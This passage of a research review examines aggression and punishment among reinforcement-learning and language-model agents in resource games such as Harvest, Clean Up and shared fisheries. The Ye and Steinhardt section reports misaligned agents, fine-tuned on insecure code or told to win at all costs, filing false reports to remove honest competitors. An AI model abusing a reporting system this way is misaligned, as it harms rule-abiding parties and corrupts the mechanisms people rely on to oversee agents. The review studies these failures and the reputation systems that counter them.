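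A better test would separate wealth from conduct. Experimenters could give some players more valuable apples and stop them from picking where few apples are left, which would make them rich cooperators among poorer defectors. If envious agents fined these cooperators more often than they fined equally distant defectors, envy would be producing antisocial punishment.

Some studies can't distinguish dislike of inequality from retaliation because the defector also earns more than the other player. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two players compete for profit by each choosing a quantity. When the experimenters made one player raise its quantity sharply, the other, a language-model agent, raised its own beyond the level that would have maximised its profit. It lowered its quantity again once its opponent did. The paper attributes this to a dislike of inequality,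 but an agent that only retaliates against defection would do much the same.

### Retests with envious groups

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retrained the 2018 agent with PPO, a newer learning method, in a seven-player Harvest game with the same fines. Selfish agents finished with a combined score of 211 per episode, while inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935. Only the beam can produce a negative score, so the inequity-averse agents must have hit each other at least 38 times per episode on average.

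The average is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of ±4,576 across eight training runs, so a few disastrous runs may account for most of it. But the inequity-averse agents also did badly on a more consistent measure, a geometric average of the agents' scores that counts negative scores as zero. Mohamed and colleagues report 0.2 for these agents, with little variation between runs, and 30.1 for the selfish ones. So hardly any inequity-averse agent earned much in any run, whether because the agents were fighting or because they had nearly stopped harvesting.

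This fits the example above, in which one fine gives its target a strong reason to fire at everybody else. It may also help explain why a single envious agent was enough in 2018, because the other four had no envy and so had less reason to fire back. But a negative score alone doesn't prove that envy caused it. One group of benevolent agents, which gained reward when they estimated that others were doing well, averaged −1,604 in the same game. With nine players, even benevolent agents that could see the others' true rewards ended far below zero.

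In Clean Up, the retest's results are closer to the original's. The inequity-averse agents collected 964 points in groups of five, compared with 248 for selfish agents. When Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights for groups of three and seven, the best settings had an envy weight of zero and a guilt weight of 0.03. Guilt helped in groups of three, but in groups of seven the difference was too small to be clear.

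Stronger guilt made agents stop eating, which a rough calculation explains. If smoothed rewards fade by 11% per step and an agent is ahead of everyone, each apple brings a total guilt penalty of about $9\beta$, which exceeds the apple's reward once $\beta$ is above roughly 0.11.

Envy doesn't always lead to lasting punishment. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) found that in two-player Clean Up, all agents, including the inequity-averse ones, fired often at the start, when their actions were still random, and soon learned to stop. In two-player Harvest, the inequity-averse pair collected 0.43 points per step, compared with 0.49 for a selfish pair, though each figure seems to come from a single run.

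### Agents that aim for a share of the reward

*Social value orientation*, a concept from psychology, describes how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an angle. If an agent earns $r_i$ and the others earn $\bar{r}_{-i}$ on average, the current angle is

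$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

Each agent has a target angle $\theta^*$ and loses $w\,|\theta^* - \theta_i|$ from its reward, where $w$ sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0° means selfishness, 45° equal rewards and 90° altruism. The rewards are again smoothed over time.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Clean Up and a version of Harvest, both with the 50-point fine. In the two mixed populations they examined closely, agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in a patch uneaten, kept further from others and cleaned more. Selfish populations punished a lot at first and then unlearned it. The study doesn't report whom agents with different targets fined.

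An agent with a target of 45° may have good reason to use a removal beam on a richer player, but no reason to fine one. In the earlier example, an agent with 2 points faces others who average 3, so its angle is 56°, or 11° too high. If it removes the leader for 25 steps and the others' incomes stay the same, the leader's smoothed reward fades from 6 to about 0.3. The agent's angle then falls to 38°, only 7° from the target. A 50-point fine would push the others' average down to −9.5 and the angle to −84°, much further from the target than before.

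An openly competitive agent might try to maximise its own reward minus the average of the others'. In a group of five, any fine costs it 1 point and lowers the others' average by 12.5, so it gains 11.5 whoever it hits, whereas an envious agent gains only by hitting players who are ahead of it. The competitive agent therefore has no motive to target cooperators over defectors, though it might still hit more cooperators if they were easier to reach.

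The main studies leave such agents out. McKee and colleagues limit their targets to the range from 0° to 90°, which excludes a preference for others to lose. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) keep the same limits in *SocialJax*, a faster set of similar games. Both groups measure cooperation by the apples left on the map and the river squares cleaned, not by who zaps whom. In several of the two-player games in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), the beam only starts an exchange between the players, so it can't serve as a punishment.

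### When the same conduct earns unequal rewards

Demir and colleagues provide the closest evidence that these comparisons misdirect attacks. In one version of their Harvest game, which has a removal beam, five agents get 1.5 points per apple and the other five get 0.5. Two agents that behave identically can therefore have very different scores, and an agent averse to inequality has an incentive to attack the higher-scoring one.

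With a 45° target, both kinds of agent fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were specifically zapping them. This is plausible and agrees with the calculation for a removal beam, but time out of the game doesn't identify who fired. The high-reward agents may also have hit each other, or spent more time where others could reach them. High-reward agents also aren't necessarily cooperators, so the result shows attacks on wealthier agents rather than on cooperators as such.

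In the same game, with an envy weight of 3, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving and left the apples to the others. An agent may learn nothing useful, including whom to punish, from a penalty it can do little to reduce.

To fix this, Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's smoothed reward so that 0 is its own lowest value so far in the episode and 1 is its highest. If a high-reward agent has 6 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and a low-reward agent has 2 on a scale from 0 to 2, both score 1 and neither counts as worse off. With this change, the high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game. But the researchers also changed the strength of each agent's preference and limited its information about distant players, so the rescaling may not fully explain the result.

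*Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) corrects the comparison differently. Before comparing rewards, an agent multiplies another player's smoothed reward by that player's effect on the surroundings, which it estimates using a counterfactual version of the previous step without that player. The comparison then accounts for how players behave, but cleaning also changes the surroundings. Unless the measure separates helpful changes from harmful ones, it could make the reward of a cleaner who has just eaten seem even larger.

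Rescaling has a similar gap because it corrects for apples being worth more to one player than to another, but not for when players receive rewards. A cooperator harvesting the patch it spared may be at the top of its reward range while the player who stripped the neighbouring patch is at the bottom of its own. An agent that dislikes being behind would still have more reason to zap the cooperator than the other player.

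## Do unfamiliar partners, newer algorithms or language models change the behaviour?

In most of these experiments, agents played only with the partners they had trained with, which can hide how they would behave with others. Agents get no practice in dealing with attackers if their group has learned not to fight, or with free-riders if everyone in the group cleans. Melting Pot, the DeepMind test suite that includes versions of Clean Up and Harvest, tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

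### Testing agents among strangers

Researchers first train a population of agents in one of the suite's games, by any method they like. They then switch off learning and put some of the agents, called *focal* players, into the same game with *background* players they have never met. The map and the rules are familiar, and only the company is new. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes three kinds of test:

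- In *resident* tests, focal players outnumber the strangers, so the question is whether the group's way of cooperating survives a few newcomers.
- In *visitor* tests, the strangers are the majority, and the focal players may have to fit in with their conventions.
- In *universalisation* tests, there are no strangers, and copies of a single trained agent fill every place. An agent that thrives by driving off peaceful players should do badly among its own copies.

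The main score is the average reward of the focal players. Agapiou and colleagues rescale it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" that trained directly on the test.

The background players are reinforcement learners too. Their designers reward them for particular events, then chain the resulting behaviours together with a simple script. One bot in Clean Up cleans only if other players are cleaning. The focal agents in the published benchmarks have memory, so unlike the 2017 agents, they could in principle retaliate against a player who shot them earlier.

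Several games in the suite give players a way to attack. These four, or groups of them, are the closest to the games discussed so far:

| Game | What an attack does |
|---|---|
| Clean Up | removes the target for 50 steps |
| Commons Harvest | sends the target out of the game to respawn, as Guo and colleagues describe it for their version |
| Allelopathic Harvest | freezes and marks the target; a second hit within 50 steps removes it and costs it 10 points |
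| Territory | players can permanently destroy land that would have brought rewards |

Agapiou and colleagues say that agents in Allelopathic Harvest could use the beam to punish others or to compete for berries. The first hit freezes its target for 25 steps and the beam recharges in 4, so one attacker can apparently land the second hit before the target can move. The first hit also marks the target, so all the other players can see that one more hit will remove it, regardless of why it was first hit.

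### What the scores can't show

In Clean Up, only agents trained on the whole group's reward did significantly better than random. But across the suite, these "prosocial" agents scored lower on average than selfish ones. In versions of Stag Hunt and another coordination game, some of them did well with each other in training but scored close to random with unfamiliar partners. According to the 2021 paper, they had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The beam in those two games only starts an exchange between players, so the result doesn't show whether prosocial agents would punish defectors if they could.

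The benchmark results are rewards, which are weak evidence about zapping. In one visitor test in Allelopathic Harvest, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that mostly plant green ones. In another, the twelve bots plant red. A red berry is worth 2 points to these visitors and a green one is worth 1, so even with no zapping they would earn half as much from green berries as from the same number of red ones. Lower rewards among the green planters therefore wouldn't show that the residents had punished the visitors for planting the wrong colour. Agapiou and colleagues also chose the bots for what they plant rather than for whom they zap.

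A resident test in the same game puts fourteen trained agents with two bots that plant either red or green. This would be a good way to test whether a group zaps players who ignore its convention, but the score measures only the residents' average income.

The 2021 paper also reports the background players' average reward and how equally it was distributed among them. Background players generally earned more alongside prosocial agents. Focal players would reduce the background players' reward by zapping them frequently, but also by eating the apples first.

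A contest held in 2023 used the same kind of score. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), an entry scored above 1 if it beat the best of Agapiou's baseline agents and below 0 if it did worse than the worst. To learn more from these results, the paper rates what each test demands and infers each entry's abilities. Two entries could still reach the same score in Harvest, one by sparing apples and the other by chasing rivals away from them.

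The entries may also have had less visual information than the game provides. Guo and colleagues note that all the academic participants shrank each grid square from 8 × 8 pixels to a single pixel. That could make it hard to tell which way another player is facing, and therefore whether it is about to fire.

Melting Pot would be well suited to measuring selectivity, the difference between the rates at which an agent zaps defectors and cooperators within range. Its software reports when one player zaps another and can take account of who they are and where it happened. The designers built the bots and know how each one behaves, so researchers wouldn't have to sort players into cooperators and defectors afterwards. They would only need to record when an agent could have fired but didn't, as well as when it fired.

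### Do current algorithms learn to guard their apples?

Guo and colleagues built SocialJax, a suite that remakes nine games, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of training in a simple game take under 3 hours, compared with 150 hours or more for the original version on the same machine. The suite includes several current learning methods, including PPO.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues changed how much agents cared about each other's rewards. The average returns include:

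| Game | Own reward only | Another player's reward counts a quarter as much | All rewards count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, no rooms | 67 | 70 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 970 |

A newer algorithm doesn't remove the dilemma. The selfish agents earned nothing in Clean Up and left hardly any apples on the Harvest maps.

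More surprisingly, the selfish agents in SocialJax earned almost the same with rooms as without. Perolat's group had found that agents could learn to keep others out of such rooms, which should give them a reason to spare the apples. If any of the SocialJax agents learned to guard a room, it didn't help the group much.

This has several possible explanations. Apples regrow at most a quarter as fast as in the 2017 game, so a room's apples are harder to preserve once other agents have been in it. The main training curves also come from agents that share one network, which may make it harder for one agent to guard while the rest forage. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in Harvest by the apples left on the map, so the agents may have fired constantly to no effect or hardly fired at all.

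Rooms helped a great deal once agents cared a little about each other, but walls can protect apples even if no agent uses the beam to defend them. Guo and colleagues found that a single defector was enough to do severe damage on the open map. With rooms, it took more than one, because a lone defector that had stripped one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

Counting zaps in this experiment would help show why agents zap each other. If all rewards count equally, an agent gains nothing by removing a competitor unless the group gains too. Aggression should therefore disappear, and any remaining zapping would need another explanation, such as protecting the apples from over-harvesters. SocialJax is fast enough that researchers could repeat the test over many training runs.

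### When language models write the players

Language models have also played these games. In the closest study, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (March 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a Python program that controls a player, rather than choosing every move. Each model receives the rules, including what the beam does, and the goal of earning each player as much as possible. Ten players then run the same program for 1,000 steps, and the model gets three chances to improve it.

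With *sparse* feedback, the model sees its previous program and the average reward. With *dense* feedback, it also sees the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a short definition of each. The groups earned the following rewards per step:

| Game | Model | First attempt | After sparse feedback | After dense feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
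| Gathering | Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Clean Up | Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Clean Up | Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

Dense feedback made little difference in Gathering and more in Clean Up. The paper's explanation is that a low reward in Clean Up can mean either too few cleaners or too many, and the extra measures in dense feedback distinguish the two. If too few players clean, the apples run out early and sustainability is low. If too many clean, they earn less than the players who eat, and equality is low. This explanation is plausible, but there were only three runs of each kind, and the ranges of results with sparse and dense feedback overlap for both models.

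The main results don't include the peace scores, so the best evidence about the beam comes from the programs. One Gathering program written with dense feedback gives each player the part of the map it can reach first, and no player fires. One written with sparse feedback also divides up the map, but its players fire if a shot straight ahead would remove an opponent, turn to line up such a shot, and chase opponents that have already been hit once. They also fire at anyone within two squares, and run away when one more hit would remove them.

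None of these conditions depends on what the opponent has done, so this is aggression, not punishment. Researchers can see this by reading the code, whereas with a neural network they would need experiments to establish it.

However, the code doesn't show how often the players fired. The map has about 120 places where apples grow, and each apple returns after 25 steps, so a group can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's programs reached about 95% of that with either kind of feedback, so any fighting reduced the group's harvest very little.

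The wording of the feedback may also partly explain the peaceful program. It defined peace in terms of aggression, with use of the beam counted as aggression and a higher score meaning less of it. The model's task was still to maximise reward, but this description made firing sound bad. The example program in the instructions, which models were given under both conditions, also never fires.

The experiment removes most of the conflict of interest. All ten players run the same code, and the model's aim is to raise their average reward. Shooting a rival removes another copy of the same program, so no separate program benefits. The setup resembles Melting Pot's universalisation test, except that here the designer knows in advance that all players will behave alike. To test whether a model would write an aggressive player, researchers could ask it to program one player and have other models program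 the rest.

Negative scores in Clean Up don't prove that players fought either, because players also lose points by cleaning. In this version, a player loses 1 point each time it cleans or fires the punishing beam, and a player hit by the beam loses 50 points and is out of the game for 25 steps. One of Claude's first attempts lost 7.9 points per step. About 155 hits in an episode would explain that, but ten players that cleaned on most steps would lose about as much.

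### Who do language-model agents punish?

In other experiments, language models make the decisions during play. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents share a fishery, vote on a rule written in ordinary language, and can give up some of their own payoff to punish each other. Each agent sees what a few others have recently done and decides whether to punish one of them, who may be an agent that followed the rule.

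The researchers gave each agent an initial belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations or catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. In a harsh environment, groups of three larger models survived longer with the altruistic beliefs, while groups of smaller models collapsed early with either type of belief. In a rich environment, smaller models often survived longer with the selfish beliefs, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. The choice of model explained much more of the variation in the rich environment than the initial beliefs did.

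These survival times don't show whether the fines fell on over-fishers. Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation collapses without punishment, but they simulated simple rule-based agents that can punish only those who exceed the group's limit. That result can't be carried over to language models that are free to punish anyone.

Ye and Steinhardt provide much better evidence about targets. Their agents compete to market products on social media, to give the answers that chatbot users prefer, or to catch fish in a shared lake. All agents know their environment's rules and can report each other. Under the simplest reporting system, one report permanently removes the target.

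Half of the agents were misaligned. In one condition, the researchers had fine-tuned them on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. In others, instructions told them to win at all costs, hinted at abusing the reporting system or explicitly told them to abuse it. Ye and Steinhardt then compared how quickly rule-breakers and rule-abiding agents left the game. A score above 1 means that the system removed rule-breakers faster, and a score below 1 means that it removed rule-abiding agents faster:

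| Environment | Fine-tuned on unrelated data | Told to win at all costs | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 1.33 | 1.97 | 0.91 |
| Chatbots | 1.10 | 2.18 | 0.74 |
| Fishery | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The fine-tuned agents filed many false reports in the first two environments but mostly accurate ones in the fishery. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was strategic. Rival marketers compete with an agent for attention whether or not they follow the rules, so the agent benefits from removing any of them. In the fishery, an over-fisher does more damage than a careful one, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the right target. For reinforcement learners, too, which rivals are worth attacking depends on whether the rivals' conduct affects the food supply.

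Instructions could override this incentive. In the same fishery, agents told to win at all costs filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents did, and most of the group was gone within three rounds. Reports now removed rule-abiding agents faster than rule-breakers.

A score below 1 more likely reflects aggression motivated by competition than antisocial punishment, although the score alone looks like the latter. Honest agents mostly reported real violations, so the misaligned agents must have reported rule-abiding agents often enough to outweigh those reports. They had no evident grievance against the rule-abiding agents, but these were competitors, and reporting them was an easy way to get rid of them.

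Ye and Steinhardt then tried systems that check reports and keep track of who makes them. In the most reliable one, an agent with $v$ valid and $f$ false reports has the reputation

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k\,(1 + 2 + \cdots + f)}$$

where $k$ sets the penalty for false reports. Everyone starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. With $k = 3$, an agent that alternates between valid and false reports falls to 0.43 after one of each and 0.21 after three of each. Its reports then have no effect unless others report the same target. In the fishery with agents told to win at all costs, this system raised the score from 0.81 to 1.91.

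An alternative is to remove any agent that files a false report. This worked very well against agents told to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. With the fine-tuned chatbots, it scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random.

### Voting to remove someone who did nothing wrong

Sometimes a group removes a member without accusing it of anything. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five language-model agents a fishery, which they governed by writing laws as short programs and voting on them. Each agent needs seven fish per round, but in the harshest version the lake can sustain a catch of only 28, enough for four agents. Unless the group has savings, one agent has to leave or starve.

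The agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Across all versions of the fishery, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named a victim, and under 2% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits.

The way the ballot presented the law mattered a great deal. Rehm took an exile law from one of the games and asked eight models to vote on different versions of it:

| What the ballot showed | Votes in favour |
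|---|---|
| A named agent leaves now | 9% |
| One unnamed agent leaves now | 15% |
| The law may remove an agent in a later round | 55% |

The delay apparently mattered more than the missing name. In the main version of this test, two thirds of the models voting on the delayed law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't overlooked the consequences.

In a separate test, Rehm added a short note to a ballot on removing one particular agent. With no note, models accepted their own removal 34% of the time when the lake couldn't feed everyone. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the self-interest note raised support for removing somebody else by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the community note.

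Another note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which existed. This note lowered support for removing another agent by 28 points, while telling voters that the removed agent would die lowered support by only 10. The agent's innocence may have affected the models' votes once the note raised the issue, or the models may have just followed the note's procedure.

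These votes aren't punishment, because the law is a response to a shortage of fish, not to an offence. They are more like the removals in Harvest that left more apples for everyone still in the game. Rehm compares votes on removing oneself with votes on removing another agent, so the results don't show whether careful fishers were safer from removal than greedy ones. When Rehm gave the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, proposals to exile anyone almost disappeared.

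Agents can also exclude cooperators for being too tolerant. In a simulated farming economy from Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the strictest agents trade only with equally strict agents, so they shut out a generous agent that would trade with anyone.

### Why the two kinds of agent are hard to compare

A reinforcement learner has to discover how to use the beam by trial and error, whereas a language model is told what the beam does before its first move. The model's training text also contains many arguments about fairness, overfishing and punishment, and may include descriptions of these particular games. Gupta and colleagues withhold the payoff formula partly because a model might otherwise reproduce a strategy from its training text.

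The peaceful Gathering program does not show that language models are less aggressive than the agents of 2017. Its ten players share an author and a goal, and each can see everything, whereas the earlier agents each pursued their own reward and saw only part of the map.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* includes a Q-learner, and Gemini's best programs collected six times as many apples as it did. But the Q-learner trained for only 1,000 episodes, compared with 40,000 in the original Gathering experiment, and half its reward came from the group's average. It is a weak baseline, and we can infer little from it about what independent learners would do with more training.

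Agents in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce, and Rehm's language models were more willing to accept their own removal when fish were scarce. These results are hard to compare because scarcity changed which actions earned the Q-learners in Gathering a reward, while the language models read about the shortage on a ballot that already proposed a removal. A single added note could also change the models' answers more than the shortage did.

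The numbers aren't on the same scale either. A firing rate counts shots per step and includes some random exploration, while a vote or a report is a deliberate choice that an agent makes at most a few times per round. The reasons language models give also don't reliably predict what they will do. Rehm's models expressed ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every version of the note, including the versions that made them much more willing to remove someone.

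Comparisons within one kind of agent are more reliable, if only one thing changes. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, for example, one set of misaligned agents filed accurate reports and another filed false ones under the same reporting system. To compare the two kinds of agent directly, researchers could put both into the same Melting Pot tests, with the same view of the map and the same bots. The language model's instructions would have to describe the beam without calling it a punishment or an attack.
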